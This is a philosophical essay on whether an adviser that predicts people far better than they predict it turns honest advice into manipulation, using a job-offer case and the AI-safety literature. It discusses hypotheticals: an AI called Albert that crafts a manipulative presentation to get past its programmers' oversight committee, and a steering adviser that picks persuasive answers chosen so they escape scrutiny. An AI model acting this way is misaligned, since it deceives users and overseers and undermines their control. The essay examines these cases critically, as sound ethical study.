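# Whether a vast capability gap turns an adviser's ordinary advice into manipulation

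## The question and the terms it needs

Advice is influence that people usually ask for. An adviser, human or AI, gives a person information, reasons or a recommendation, and the person then decides what to do. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when such influence becomes improper, as have AI researchers more recently. The question is harder when the adviser understands the person far better than the person understands the adviser, because the adviser can then predict what the person will do in response to each possible answer. Some conclude that all advice from such an adviser is manipulation, even if it is true and well meant. Others hold that a gap in understanding, however wide, is not enough to make advice manipulative.

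Suppose a woman has an offer from another firm and asks her adviser whether she should leave her job. The adviser could give several honest answers. It could start with the better pay and end with the risk, or do the reverse. It could ask her what she would regret, or tell her that nobody else can make this decision for her. The adviser can foresee how she will respond to each answer: after one she resigns, after another she stays for a year, and after another she calls her sister to talk it through. Refusing to answer would also have a foreseeable effect, so the adviser has to choose. The standard it chooses by is its selection rule, which might be to give the clearest answer or the one most likely to get her to resign. She sees only the answer she gets, not the rule or the other possible answers.

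Many people put this sort of question to AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find roughly 38,000, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that 26% of those were about careers. That would be close to 10,000 conversations. The article adds that people would normally take such questions to a therapist, a mentor or someone close to them. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people rely on language models for subjective personal questions, had participants choose a dilemma and describe their own version of it. The dilemmas included whether to take a job offer or stay, and when to tell the team about a resignation.

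These figures show that people ask for advice, but not that any present system can foresee what the woman will do. The adviser's ability to foresee it is an assumption of the case.

### Three gaps

The term "capability asymmetry" covers at least three different advantages an adviser may have over the person it advises. If a woman is deciding whether to join another firm, for example, the adviser may know more about the subject, such as the firm's accounts and how people fare after similar moves. It may also know more about her, for example that she overrates risk when she is tired, or that her father's opinion sways her more than figures do. And it may be better at choosing words, so that the same facts persuade her more when it presents them than when someone else does.

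Human advisers often have one of these without the others. A doctor knows far more about kidneys than a new patient does, but she barely knows him and may explain things badly. A car salesman may know less about the car than a buyer who has read every review, and he has never met this buyer, but he has learned from practice to anticipate objections and have answers ready. A close friend may know little about kidneys or cars and argue badly, but still know what someone will decide before the conversation starts.

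The friend knows the woman deeply, yet nobody finds him sinister. Part of the reason may be that the knowledge is mutual. She can predict him about as well as he can predict her, and she discounts what he tells her because she knows he never liked her boss. A *modelling asymmetry* exists only where the adviser predicts the person's responses far better than the person predicts the adviser's, so knowing someone well is not enough to create one. The adviser in the job case does have this asymmetry.

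The technologist Louis Rosenberg gives a longer list of gaps in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), which names seven asymmetries between people and the AI agents that may soon talk to them through smart glasses. Two of them, information and intelligence, concern the subject under discussion. Three concern the person being advised. The agent may hold a profile of her tastes and politics while she knows nothing about the agent (familiarity); it may read her face and voice while its own expressions are invented (emotion); and the platform behind it may keep a record of which tactics worked on her while she meets what looks like a string of different characters (continuity). Strategic asymmetry, meaning an agent's training in sales tactics, negotiation and human biases, is mostly skill with words. Authority asymmetry differs from the other six because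 it is the person's own readiness to defer to a system she believes is cleverer than she is. The other gaps may produce that deference, but she could defer just as readily to an adviser with no real advantage.

Rosenberg holds that several of these asymmetries have no equivalent in dealings between humans. That seems right for familiarity and continuity, since a customer can at least judge a salesman by his face and history. It is less convincing for information, because a patient can't check what a specialist tells him during the appointment either, so the difference looks like one of degree. Rosenberg is also mainly worried about agents that work for a paying sponsor. The job case deliberately leaves the sponsor out, because a commission from the other firm would be reason enough to object, regardless of how well the adviser could predict the person's response.

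Some experimental evidence supports treating the gaps separately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice tailored to the individual, treats the person's own grasp of the topic as a separate factor from the tailoring. In an exploratory finding, participants who rated their expertise lower reported more influence and were more susceptible in what they did. Some of what looks like skill with words may also be the volume and speed of the writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI lost its lead over elite debaters only when the experimenters limited it to human message lengths and response times.

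People ordinarily consult an adviser, such as a doctor, because the adviser knows more about the subject. If a vast capability gap affects advice in some special way, the most likely reason is the asymmetry in how well the two parties can model each other, perhaps combined with the verbal skill to exploit it.

### Coercion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Coercion works by limiting a person's options. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Allen Wood in counting a person as coerced if they either had no choice or acted because there was "no acceptable alternative", as under a severe threat. An adviser who threatened to ruin the woman's reputation in her profession unless she resigned would be coercing her.

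Rational persuasion gives a person relevant reasons and evidence to weigh. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that the persuader's goals must be transparent and that the persuasion must succeed only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The adviser is persuading her rationally if it sets out the salaries, the notice period and the new firm's debts, explains why it thinks she should go, and leaves her to check the figures.

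Manipulation is harder to define. It is a form of influence that is neither coercion nor plain rational persuasion, and people commonly think it wrongs its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) introduces it with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing but she plans to do another. After reasoning with her fails, he might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or play on her fears. He might also make her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice, which is the tactic on this list that an adviser should worry about most.

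The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion by writing that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But some cases fall in between, and one of the earliest in the literature involves an adviser. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms. They count this as manipulation. It isn't coercion, because refusing would have been awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly so, and it isn't rational persuasion, because nobody convinced him that the drug was the best course. The physician needs only a role and the power to prescribe to influence the patient this way, not special insight into him.

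Some influence is not coercion, rational persuasion, or manipulation. A man who wears a good suit to an interview is trying to influence the panel, and the suit is poor evidence of what he will be like on an ordinary working day, but few people would say that he manipulates anyone. Manipulation must therefore have some further feature, and theorists disagree about whether it is trickery, pressure, or some way of bypassing the person's reason. The same disagreement appears in current work on AI. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common definition on which the person lacks full awareness or understanding of the influence, and warns that researchers dispute where the line falls. An open guilt trip could count as manipulation under the first definition but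 not the second.

The job case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Every answer the adviser might give consists of truths relevant to the decision, which looks like rational persuasion. But the adviser chooses which truths to give and in what order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing nutrition labels, that even pure information might be manipulative because of how it is selected.

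Even if the advice is rational persuasion and not manipulation, the adviser may still overstep. Gabriel and colleagues discuss *transformative choices*, the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for choices that change what a person values and let her learn things she could learn only by making them. Choosing a career is a standard example. Akhlaghi argues that an adviser may wrong someone who faces such a choice even by openly giving her good reasons, because she has a right to find out for herself who she will become. The woman's decision might qualify if she were leaving accountancy for the priesthood, but probably not if she were only moving to another accounts department.

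### Ordinary and global manipulation

In the philosophy of free will, "manipulation" also has another meaning, usually the wholesale programming or reprogramming of a person's mind by a supernatural being, a neurological engineer or a regime of brainwashing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *global manipulation*. Most people agree that its victims lack free will. Some philosophers argue from this that nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely, because such a universe shapes everyone as thoroughly as the engineer shapes his victim.

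Irving's tactics are *ordinary manipulation*. They use everyday means to work on a few of Tonya's beliefs or feelings, and she remains recognisably herself. The job case belongs in the same category. Even an adviser that can foresee the woman's response to every sentence has only words to work with, unlike an engineer with access to her brain. It leaves most of what she believes and wants unchanged.

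Few philosophers have explored how the two kinds connect, and the distinction may be less clear over time than in a single conversation. Gabriel and colleagues worry that an AI assistant's small effects on behaviour could add up until a person's life has taken a markedly different course. That would still fall short of reprogramming, but somebody who consulted the same adviser about every decision for twenty years would be harder to classify than somebody who asked it once about a job.

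### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Someone who says that all of a superior adviser's advice is manipulation might mean that the advice is the same kind of influence as Irving's, or that the adviser does wrong by giving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these issues into the *identification question* (which influences are manipulative?) and the *evaluation question* (when is manipulation wrong, and why?).

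Answering the identification question doesn't answer the evaluation question. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a guilt trip to stop her. Many people would call that manipulation but think he did right on balance, though they might still wish he had found another way. Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Some philosophers call it *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something always counts against it but other considerations can outweigh it. Others consider it only presumptively wrong, so that in some settings, such as a poker bluff or a tear-jerking play, nothing counts against it.

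Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would settle both questions at once. Wood objects that this definition assumes the moral verdict, when a moral argument should point to facts about the situation that justify that verdict. Gabriel and colleagues also prefer definitions that leave the moral question open.

How serious a charge of manipulation is depends on how broadly the accuser defines the term. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen defines it so broadly that it includes much everyday tact and reassurance, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. By that definition, it might be fairly easy to show that an adviser with a large modelling asymmetry always manipulates, but that would be no great cause for alarm. Akbulut and colleagues define the term more narrowly and treat manipulation as always pro tanto harmful. Their charge would be serious, but harder to prove against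 an adviser who told the woman nothing but relevant truths. Anyone who shows that the adviser manipulates in Cohen's sense and then condemns the adviser for manipulation in Akbulut and colleagues' sense is equivocating.

### Act, result or relationship

"Improper influence" describes the central worry better than "manipulation" because it also covers wrongs such as undue influence. In law, a court may set aside a gift or contract for undue influence if one person obtained it by misusing their power over another. The central question is what makes influence improper.

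An adviser's behaviour does not always predict the effects of its advice. Akbulut and colleagues separate *process harm*, the manipulative cues a model uses, from *outcome harm*, which they approximate by measuring changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, they found that a model's using more cues did not consistently predict more success in changing beliefs and behaviour. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties, and those terms are different for a customer than for a friend.

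The adviser's answer to the woman could be improper because of the act, the result or the relationship. If the impropriety lies in the act, it depends on how the adviser chose its answer and put it to her. If it lies in the result, it depends on whether her choice harms her, or whether she would stand by it once she understood how she came to make it. If it lies in the relationship, the same words could be proper from a friend whom she can read and contradict, but improper from an adviser whom she can neither check nor do without.

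## The argument that prediction turns every answer into manipulation

If the adviser in the job case knows what the woman will do after each possible answer, it may seem to manipulate her whichever answer it gives. The argument has four premises:

1. The adviser foresees how she will respond to every answer it could give, including a refusal to answer.
2. In choosing an answer, it therefore chooses her response.
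3. She can neither detect this nor correct for it.
4. Anyone who chooses another person's response in a way that she can neither detect nor correct for is manipulating her.

It follows that all the adviser's answers are manipulation. None of the premises requires lying, pressure or a bad motive, so the conclusion applies even if the adviser is honest and kind. Staying silent doesn't avoid it either, because the first premise covers silence.

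Apart from the empirical question of how well anyone can predict people, most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. One view that supports it is that manipulation is hidden influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They define manipulation as influencing someone in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The woman knows that the adviser is influencing her, since she asked it to, but she doesn't know which answers it rejected or why, and she can't easily find out.

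### Three versions of the argument

Douglas Reay gives one version of the argument in *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, published on the online forum LessWrong. He imagines a young AI called Albert that wants to be open with its programmers. Albert discovers that a financial company is letting a rival AI improve itself without restraint, so it prepares a neutral slide presentation asking the programmers to let it improve faster too. It predicts that they will follow the contract they signed and refer the request to an oversight committee, which Albert thinks will be too slow. It then drafts a second presentation, with phrases that echo horror films the programmers have seen and graphs that exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth. Albert predicts that this one will work. Reay asks which of the two it should show them.

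One contributor to the discussion replied that Albert's internal safeguards should suspend it as soon as it starts to optimise anything using a prediction of the programmers' reactions. Another asked how Albert could ever avoid doing that, since it will always want something from the programmers, if only information about their values. A contributor called VAuroch went further, arguing that someone who can reliably predict your reactions "cannot help but manipulate you", because they already know what effect any information they provide will have. By this standard, even using slides instead of plain text is manipulation if Albert knows that the programmers will react differently to the two formats.

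VAuroch was defending the view that Albert may manipulate the programmers when they would later be glad of it, not condemning advice. That defence is easier to make if Albert cannot talk to them without manipulating them. But if both presentations are manipulative, calling them manipulative doesn't explain what is worse about the one with the horror films, and Reay's question still needs an answer.

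Stuart Armstrong, in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming perfect prediction. He imagines that he wants only to inform a less intelligent listener of something important. He will simplify, omit some arguably relevant details, stress whatever helps the listener follow him and play down whatever would confuse them. A clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring truthfulness doesn't separate the two, since a manipulator can tell the whole truth and still choose the order in which to present it. Armstrong concludes that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, though he thinks extreme manipulation is still recognisably different and that banning particular practices may help. His conclusion is weaker than that of the four-premise argument, because the lack of an exact boundary doesn't make every explanation manipulative.

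Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make a future brain-like AI safe, gives the most developed version of this argument. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he traces the idea of manipulation to ordinary intuitions about free will. People picture the self as an uncaused source of action. When Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will instead of hers, so they say he manipulated her. But a confident explanation of why someone wants something seems to leave less room for her will. For example, once Byrnes knows that a hormone from his empty stomach makes him want food, he can see himself as partly the hormone's puppet.

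A person's decisions and even her deepest desires really do result from her biology and circumstances, and someone with a very good model of her can see how in every case. Byrnes therefore holds that the better we can model someone, the less sense it makes to say that she is exercising her agency, or that we are or aren't manipulating her. He compares influencing such a person to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody wonders whether they are letting the rocks express themselves.

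This differs somewhat from the conclusion of the four-premise argument. If Byrnes is right, then at the limit of perfect modelling there is no longer a fact about whether the adviser manipulates the woman, so it would be wrong to say either that all its advice is manipulation or that none is. Byrnes also says it is only his current guess that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for building safe AI.

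### The job case with numbers

Suppose the adviser has four answers to choose from, all true and relevant. It forecasts the chance that the woman will leave her job after each one. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Chance that she leaves | A selection rule that would pick it |
|---|---|---|
| The new firm's debts, then the pay | 30% | Keep her where she is |
| The points for and against, in the order she raised them | 45% | Change her mind as little as possible |
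| The two jobs compared item by item | 62% | Be as clear as possible |
| The pay, then the two promotions that went to her colleagues, then the debts | 81% | Get her to leave |

If the adviser declined to answer, the chance would be 43 per cent, so the 45 per cent answer suits an adviser that wants to change her mind as little as possible.

The adviser chooses her odds of leaving, within a range of 51 percentage points, but not exactly her response, since she might stay after the last answer or leave after the first. That range comes from her openness to influence, not from the quality of the forecast. If she had already made up her mind, so that all four answers gave a 95 per cent chance of leaving, the adviser could predict her response better, but its choice of answer wouldn't change her odds. Accurate prediction gives an adviser control only over people whose decision still depends on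 what it tells them.

Now suppose she receives the item-by-item comparison. An adviser whose rule is to be clear would give her that answer, and an adviser trying to get her to leave might give it in exactly the same words. The 81 per cent answer would be more effective, but the second adviser predicts that she will read it aloud to her sister, who will ask why it makes so much of the promotions. It therefore chooses the comparison, as the most effective answer that nobody will question.

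She can't tell from those words which adviser she has. If she thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance it was steering her, she should still think so afterwards, because both advisers would have sent the comparison. She could ask, but a steering adviser would also foresee which reply would reassure her. The argument is right that she can't detect the selection rule from a single answer, and the more careful a steering adviser is, the more its answers look like an innocent one's.

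The two advisers would act differently if the forecasts changed. Suppose a second woman, who has recently had a scare over money, asks the same question about the same two firms. She would have only a 20 per cent chance of leaving if she received the comparison, but a 75 per cent chance if she received an answer about how secure the new contract is. The clear adviser still sends the comparison, and the steering adviser sends the answer about the contract. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a similar general test. A manipulator adapts its arguments so that every listener reaches the same conclusion, and a bystander who knows what the manipulator wants can predict the outcome without knowing who is listening. With honest counsel, the outcome depends on the listener. The commenter accepts that, under this test, manipulation depends on how the adviser decides and not on any particular words.

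This is a problem for the fourth premise. Both advisers know the odds, and the woman can't see how either chose. But only one uses the forecasts to get a particular result, so it seems odd to call both manipulators.

### Parents and teachers

A mother whose six-year-old son is climbing a wall often knows what he will do if she tells him to be careful, and what he will do if she tells him that his cousin broke an arm on it. She chooses what to say based on these predictions, and he has no idea that she is doing so. The first three premises are about as true of her as they can be of any human. If the fourth is also true, good parents routinely manipulate their children.

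A defender could reply that parents predict only roughly, while the adviser predicts almost perfectly. But then a mother would become more manipulative as she gets to know her son, and it seems more natural to think she becomes a better mother. If she learns that he hears "be careful" as a dare, she stops saying it. The defender could instead accept that good parents manipulate their children but say they are usually right to. That is consistent, but only if "manipulation" is used about as broadly as Cohen uses it.

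A better reply is that parents have a special licence because they are responsible for children who can't yet judge for themselves, while the woman is an adult who asked a question. The example of a teacher with adult students avoids this difficulty. A commenter objected to Armstrong that, on his account, a teacher who aims to improve a student's understanding is manipulating the student. Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, do regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He meant that people draw on their own values when they decide where teaching ends and indoctrination begins, not that these groups are right. That may be true of a course on the origins of life, but it is harder to believe of an evening bookkeeping class whose teacher knows exactly which worked example will clear up the students' confusion about depreciation.

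Byrnes considers whether his own argument would rule out human helpfulness. He suggests that people manage to help each other partly because they keep thinking in terms of free will, even when they reject the idea in theory. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the path of a lunar probe and still see the moon seem to follow her home at night. The false impression does no harm because she doesn't use it in her calculations. He worries that an AI that predicts people precisely might likewise stop using the idea of manipulation when it plans. He adds that people who become good at influencing others mostly take full advantage of that skill and call it counsel or inspiration.

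This is a reason to fear that a highly capable adviser would stop caring whether it manipulates anyone, but it doesn't show that advice and manipulation are the same. The bookkeeping teacher could also stop caring whether her students understand depreciation or only repeat her phrases, and understanding would still be different from repetition.

### Foreseeing a response and aiming at it

A dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt, but she isn't drilling to cause pain, and she would still drill if it were painless. Similarly, the clear adviser knows that its answer will give the woman a 62 per cent chance of leaving, but it would send the same answer if the figure were 20 per cent. The second premise, that in choosing an answer the adviser chooses the woman's response, blurs the difference between foreseeing an effect and aiming at it. The premise is true if it means that the adviser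 knowingly picks one of several outcomes. But the fourth premise is plausible only if choosing a response means picking the answer *in order to* produce it.

Byrnes discusses an AI that gives people relevant information without optimising for what they end up wanting, and he says this idea fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well. He rejects it because he thinks it would make the AI useless for the work he most wants from it, which is finding and explaining important and surprising truths. An adviser who doesn't care what the listener believes afterwards will explain badly. He would like something closer to a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer way to correct them. This means trying to produce particular beliefs, and since desires depend on beliefs, it will also affect what people want.

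He is surely right that a good explainer has to care whether people understand, but aiming at understanding is different from aiming at a decision. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments without trying to influence what they conclude. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it because of some bias, the AI wouldn't press them further. In the job case, the adviser might notice that the woman has misread when the new firm's debts fall due, and rewrite the sentence until she understands it. If she still hands in her notice, the adviser doesn't try to change her mind.

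It is hard to decide what she has to understand. Another commenter under Armstrong's post uses a simple model to show that true information can improve someone's picture of the world and still lead her to a worse choice. In the job case, suppose the woman estimates the value of staying at 1 and of leaving at 2, when the true values are 1/2 and 2/3. She overrates both options but ranks them correctly, so she would leave. The adviser then gives her a great deal of accurate information about the new firm and none about her present one. Her estimate for leaving drops to the correct 2/3, while her estimate for staying remains 1. She now stays and is worse off by 1/6, even though every belief that changed became more accurate.

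The commenter would call this manipulation if the adviser did it on purpose. An adviser could also do it by accident, because it knew more about one firm than the other. Aiming at understanding is therefore a sound rule only if the understanding covers everything that matters to the choice. The adviser has to judge what matters, and it may judge badly even in good faith. As another reader of Byrnes's post points out, someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory is also trying hard to make people understand, and may feel no different from the disagreeable nerd.

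"Aim" need not mean a conscious intention either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones produce more of some target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The algorithm may have no intentions, but it still selects whatever steers people towards that behaviour. Some philosophers would not call this manipulation, and others would use the word in a looser sense. To the recipient, it matters more that the system selected the message for its effect on her than whether it intended that effect.

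### Predictable choices that are still one's own

Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully determined it. On their view, a choice is a person's own because of how she made it, for instance by weighing her reasons, so it can be her own even if others foresaw it. Suppose a friend finds a wallet, and everyone who knows her predicts that she will hand it in because she is honest. We wouldn't consider her any less responsible for returning it because they predicted it.

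A reader of Byrnes's post quotes him making the same point elsewhere. If a person's actions can be predicted from physics, the prediction includes her thinking it over, consulting her goals and then deciding, so determinism would not bypass her deliberation. Byrnes replied that he had never meant to present the idea as original, which suggests that he and the compatibilists disagree less about the facts than about whether the ordinary notion of agency is compatible with them. He thinks most people's notion includes an uncaused self and is mistaken in that respect. A compatibilist can accept this and still keep the part of the notion that matters when someone is deciding about a job.

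Compatibilists also have an answer to the claim that agency fades as the observer's model improves. How well the adviser can predict the woman depends partly on the adviser, so replacing it with one that barely knew her would not make her any more the author of her decision. A determinist who denies free will cannot place special blame on the adviser either, because by that reasoning she would have been just as unfree if she had asked nobody.

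Compatibilism doesn't clear the steering adviser, however. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation typically leaves its target to make her own choice and relies on her doing so. Massimo Renzo argues that the manipulator takes over a person's ability to reason and act and uses it for the manipulator's purposes. If either is right, the woman could weigh the pay and the promotions with complete freedom after the 81 per cent answer and still have been manipulated. The compatibilist reply defeats the argument that a predictable choice isn't really hers and is therefore manipulated. It leaves open whether an adviser may pick its words to get her to leave.

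### When no neutral answer exists

A surgeon who tells patients the odds of surviving an operation has to choose how to word them. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The surgeon could give both figures, but one would have to come first. Defenders of *nudges*, small deliberate changes to how people encounter a choice, sometimes argue that choosing such an influence deliberately isn't manipulation, because some influence of this kind is unavoidable. The adviser could offer the same defence, since all four of its answers push the woman one way or another.

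The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The crowding excuses accidental bumps, but not that one. Similarly, any answer will have some effect on the woman, but that doesn't entitle the adviser to pick the 81 per cent answer because it wants her gone.

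The example gives a reason to object to steering, but it doesn't show that everything the adviser does is steering. Jones's other bumps are accidents, whereas an adviser with perfect foresight never has accidents. A passenger who could foresee every lurch of the train, and whom he would fall against wherever he stood, would still have to stand somewhere. If he stood by the door because his stop was next, he wouldn't be pushing anyone out of the carriage, even though he knew whose shoulder he would hit.

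The adviser might try to avoid choosing her response by taking silence as a neutral baseline. Byrnes discusses a stopgap from Max Harms, who also writes on AI safety, that would penalise an AI for changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant their basic values and not their plans, so the AI could tell him that a shop was closed but not tell him harrowing stories that made him care more about pigs. Under that rule, the adviser could tell the woman about the debts but couldn't try to make her care less about money. Harms admits that the rule would also discourage harmless conversations that change people in ways they would welcome, such as one about the history of philosophy. Another possible baseline is what the woman would want after ideal reflection. The adviser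 can't use either baseline to choose among the four answers if all of them leave the woman's basic values unchanged.

The adviser could also draw lots, giving each of the four answers an equal chance. Her probability of leaving would then average 54.5 per cent, and no preference about her future would influence which answer she got. But three times out of four she would get a less clear answer than the adviser could have given her, and the adviser would know this when it chose to draw lots.

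The adviser could instead decline to make the forecasts. In the discussion of Albert, one contributor argues that a safe AI shouldn't simulate how it might manipulate its programmers, and another replies that without such simulations the AI can't tell whether a rule against manipulation is worth keeping. An adviser that never predicts the woman's reactions also can't foresee that she will misread the line about the debts, so it won't rewrite that line.

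## The view that manipulation depends on how the adviser acts

The steering adviser and the clear adviser have the same forecasts. If only the steering adviser manipulates the woman, then manipulation must depend on what an adviser does, not on what it can do. A locksmith who could open every door in her street isn't a burglar until she breaks into a house. She wrongs nobody by having the skill, though it would make burglary easier and her neighbours might reasonably want to know more about her character.

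People also manipulate others who are stronger or cleverer than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that children often resort to manipulation because they have no other way to get what they want, and it quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who thinks that prisoners may use it as a low-key way of fighting back. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, retells a story in which students of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for his work on conditioning, paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. Soon he was lecturing from the hallway. The students presumably knew less about conditioning than he did. Manipulation therefore doesn't require superior ability, and the example of the bookkeeping teacher suggests that superior ability isn't enough for it either.

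An adviser can also do wrong by holding back. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, and how much, someone tries to influence others. The opposite vice includes withholding helpful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home. By that standard, an adviser that foresaw the woman's mistake about the debts but kept quiet to avoid influencing her would have failed her too.

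Philosophers who think manipulation depends on conduct disagree about which conduct matters. Their accounts lead to different verdicts on the job case, and some make the adviser's superior ability relevant again.

### Bypassing reason

On one popular account, a manipulator bypasses or subverts the other person's capacity to reason. In the clearest hypothetical example, a subliminal message makes people buy Coke without weighing the decision, as legend has it, and the advertiser has plainly manipulated them.

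Most manipulators, however, need their victims to think. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) tests several versions of the account against examples. In one, a politician quotes scripture to religious voters although he doubts that God exists. He doesn't bypass their reason, because his plan depends on their inferring that he is like them. Another version says that manipulators interfere with reasoning, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. Gorin's counterexample is a doctor who thinks a treatment would be futile for his ninety-year-old patient. He tells her what share of patients die instead of what share survive, and because of that wording she turns the treatment down. He manipulates her without interfering with her reasoning, by exploiting a flaw that was already there.

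A defender could widen the account again, so that manipulation is any influence that stops a person's reason from working as it should. On one version, reason works as it should when it serves the aims and beliefs the person already has. Gorin's counterexample to this version is Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living if God didn't exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over and takes his own life, as his beliefs recommended. James manipulated him, even though Jacques's reason served the aims and beliefs he already had.

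If the job of reason is instead to lead people to what they really have reason to do, the defender can explain what went wrong with Jacques. Gorin replies with the case of a man who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust him. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie, so everything he told you was sound, and you had good reason to trust him. Gorin still thinks that if you later read the man's journal, you could fairly complain that he had been manipulating you all along. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate using only good reasons, because a manipulator cares only whether a reason works, and good reasons sometimes work best.

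The example is convincing about the two-month scheme as a whole, but less so about each piece of advice in it. The scheme seems manipulative largely because the plan behind it is hidden. The same is true of Gorin's other main case, in which a presidential candidate argues well for popular policies only so that she can win office and act on global warming, which most of her voters don't want her to do. Someone could accept both cases and still believe that a good argument never manipulates anyone if the person offering it is open about their aims.

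In the job case, the item-by-item comparison helps the woman reason about her choice. If manipulation means bypassing or subverting reason, then even the steering adviser doesn't manipulate her by sending it. The 81 per cent answer might be manipulative if it leads her to give her resentment about the promotions too much weight. On Gorin's argument, the steering adviser's comparison may still be manipulative, since the adviser offers good reasons only because they will get her to leave.

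### Hidden influence

The argument that prediction turns every answer into manipulation relies on only part of the hidden-influence view. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) says that influence is manipulative only if the person "couldn't easily become aware of" it, the influencer intends it, and it works by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. So the clear adviser doesn't manipulate the woman merely because she can't see how it chose its answer.

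The definition works best in one of their examples. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertising. Susser and colleagues ask readers to imagine a bank that similarly finds people who are desperate for money and shows them advertisements for high-interest loans. The borrowers know they have seen an advertisement, but they don't know that the bank showed it to them at that time because they were desperate for money.

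Open pressure is the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do most people who use guilt trips. Susser and colleagues suspect that in many such cases the person tried to hide the strategy and failed. They would call someone who often does this manipulative, but would say that the manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it, because people can adjust for an influence once they know about it. That may be right about flattery, but it doesn't fit nagging, since the parent understands what the teenager is doing and buys the phone anyway.

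Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation threatens autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be fully autonomous while somebody manipulates her, and that only empirical testing could show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. If that is right, the steering adviser's hidden influence isn't enough to show that the woman's decision is less her own.

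The word "easily" makes the ability gap relevant again. Suppose the adviser sends the 81 per cent answer to two people in the same position. One sells cars for a living and notices at once that the answer stirs up her grievance just before it mentions the debts. The other wouldn't notice even if she read it ten times. The adviser has done the same thing to both of them for the same purpose. But because the second person can't see it, by this definition the adviser manipulates her, and at most attempts to manipulate the saleswoman.

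So a gap in ability isn't manipulation by itself, but it helps determine which acts are. As the gap widens, more of the ways an adviser might exploit a person's weaknesses are hidden from that person, even if the adviser doesn't try to hide them. A defender of the view could reply that an influence is covert only if an ordinary adult couldn't easily notice it. That would tie the definition more closely to the act. But then exploiting an unusually trusting client with tricks that most people would see through wouldn't count as manipulation, and the change would make no difference when the adviser is far more capable than any ordinary adult.

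The adviser could also tell the woman why it put the promotions where it did, which would make that influence open. How much such explanations help people is an empirical question.

### Trickery

Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can operate. The levers are at their ideal settings when a person believes what is true, attends to what is relevant, wants what they think they have most reason to want, and feels emotions that fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings. Iago does this in *Othello* when he uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to make Othello jealous, although Othello's wife is faithful.

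On Noggle's account, many influences that involve no false statements are manipulative. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. What he says is true but irrelevant to their decision. Leaving out relevant facts can also be manipulative, as when a charity collector doesn't mention that most of the money goes on salaries and other overheads.

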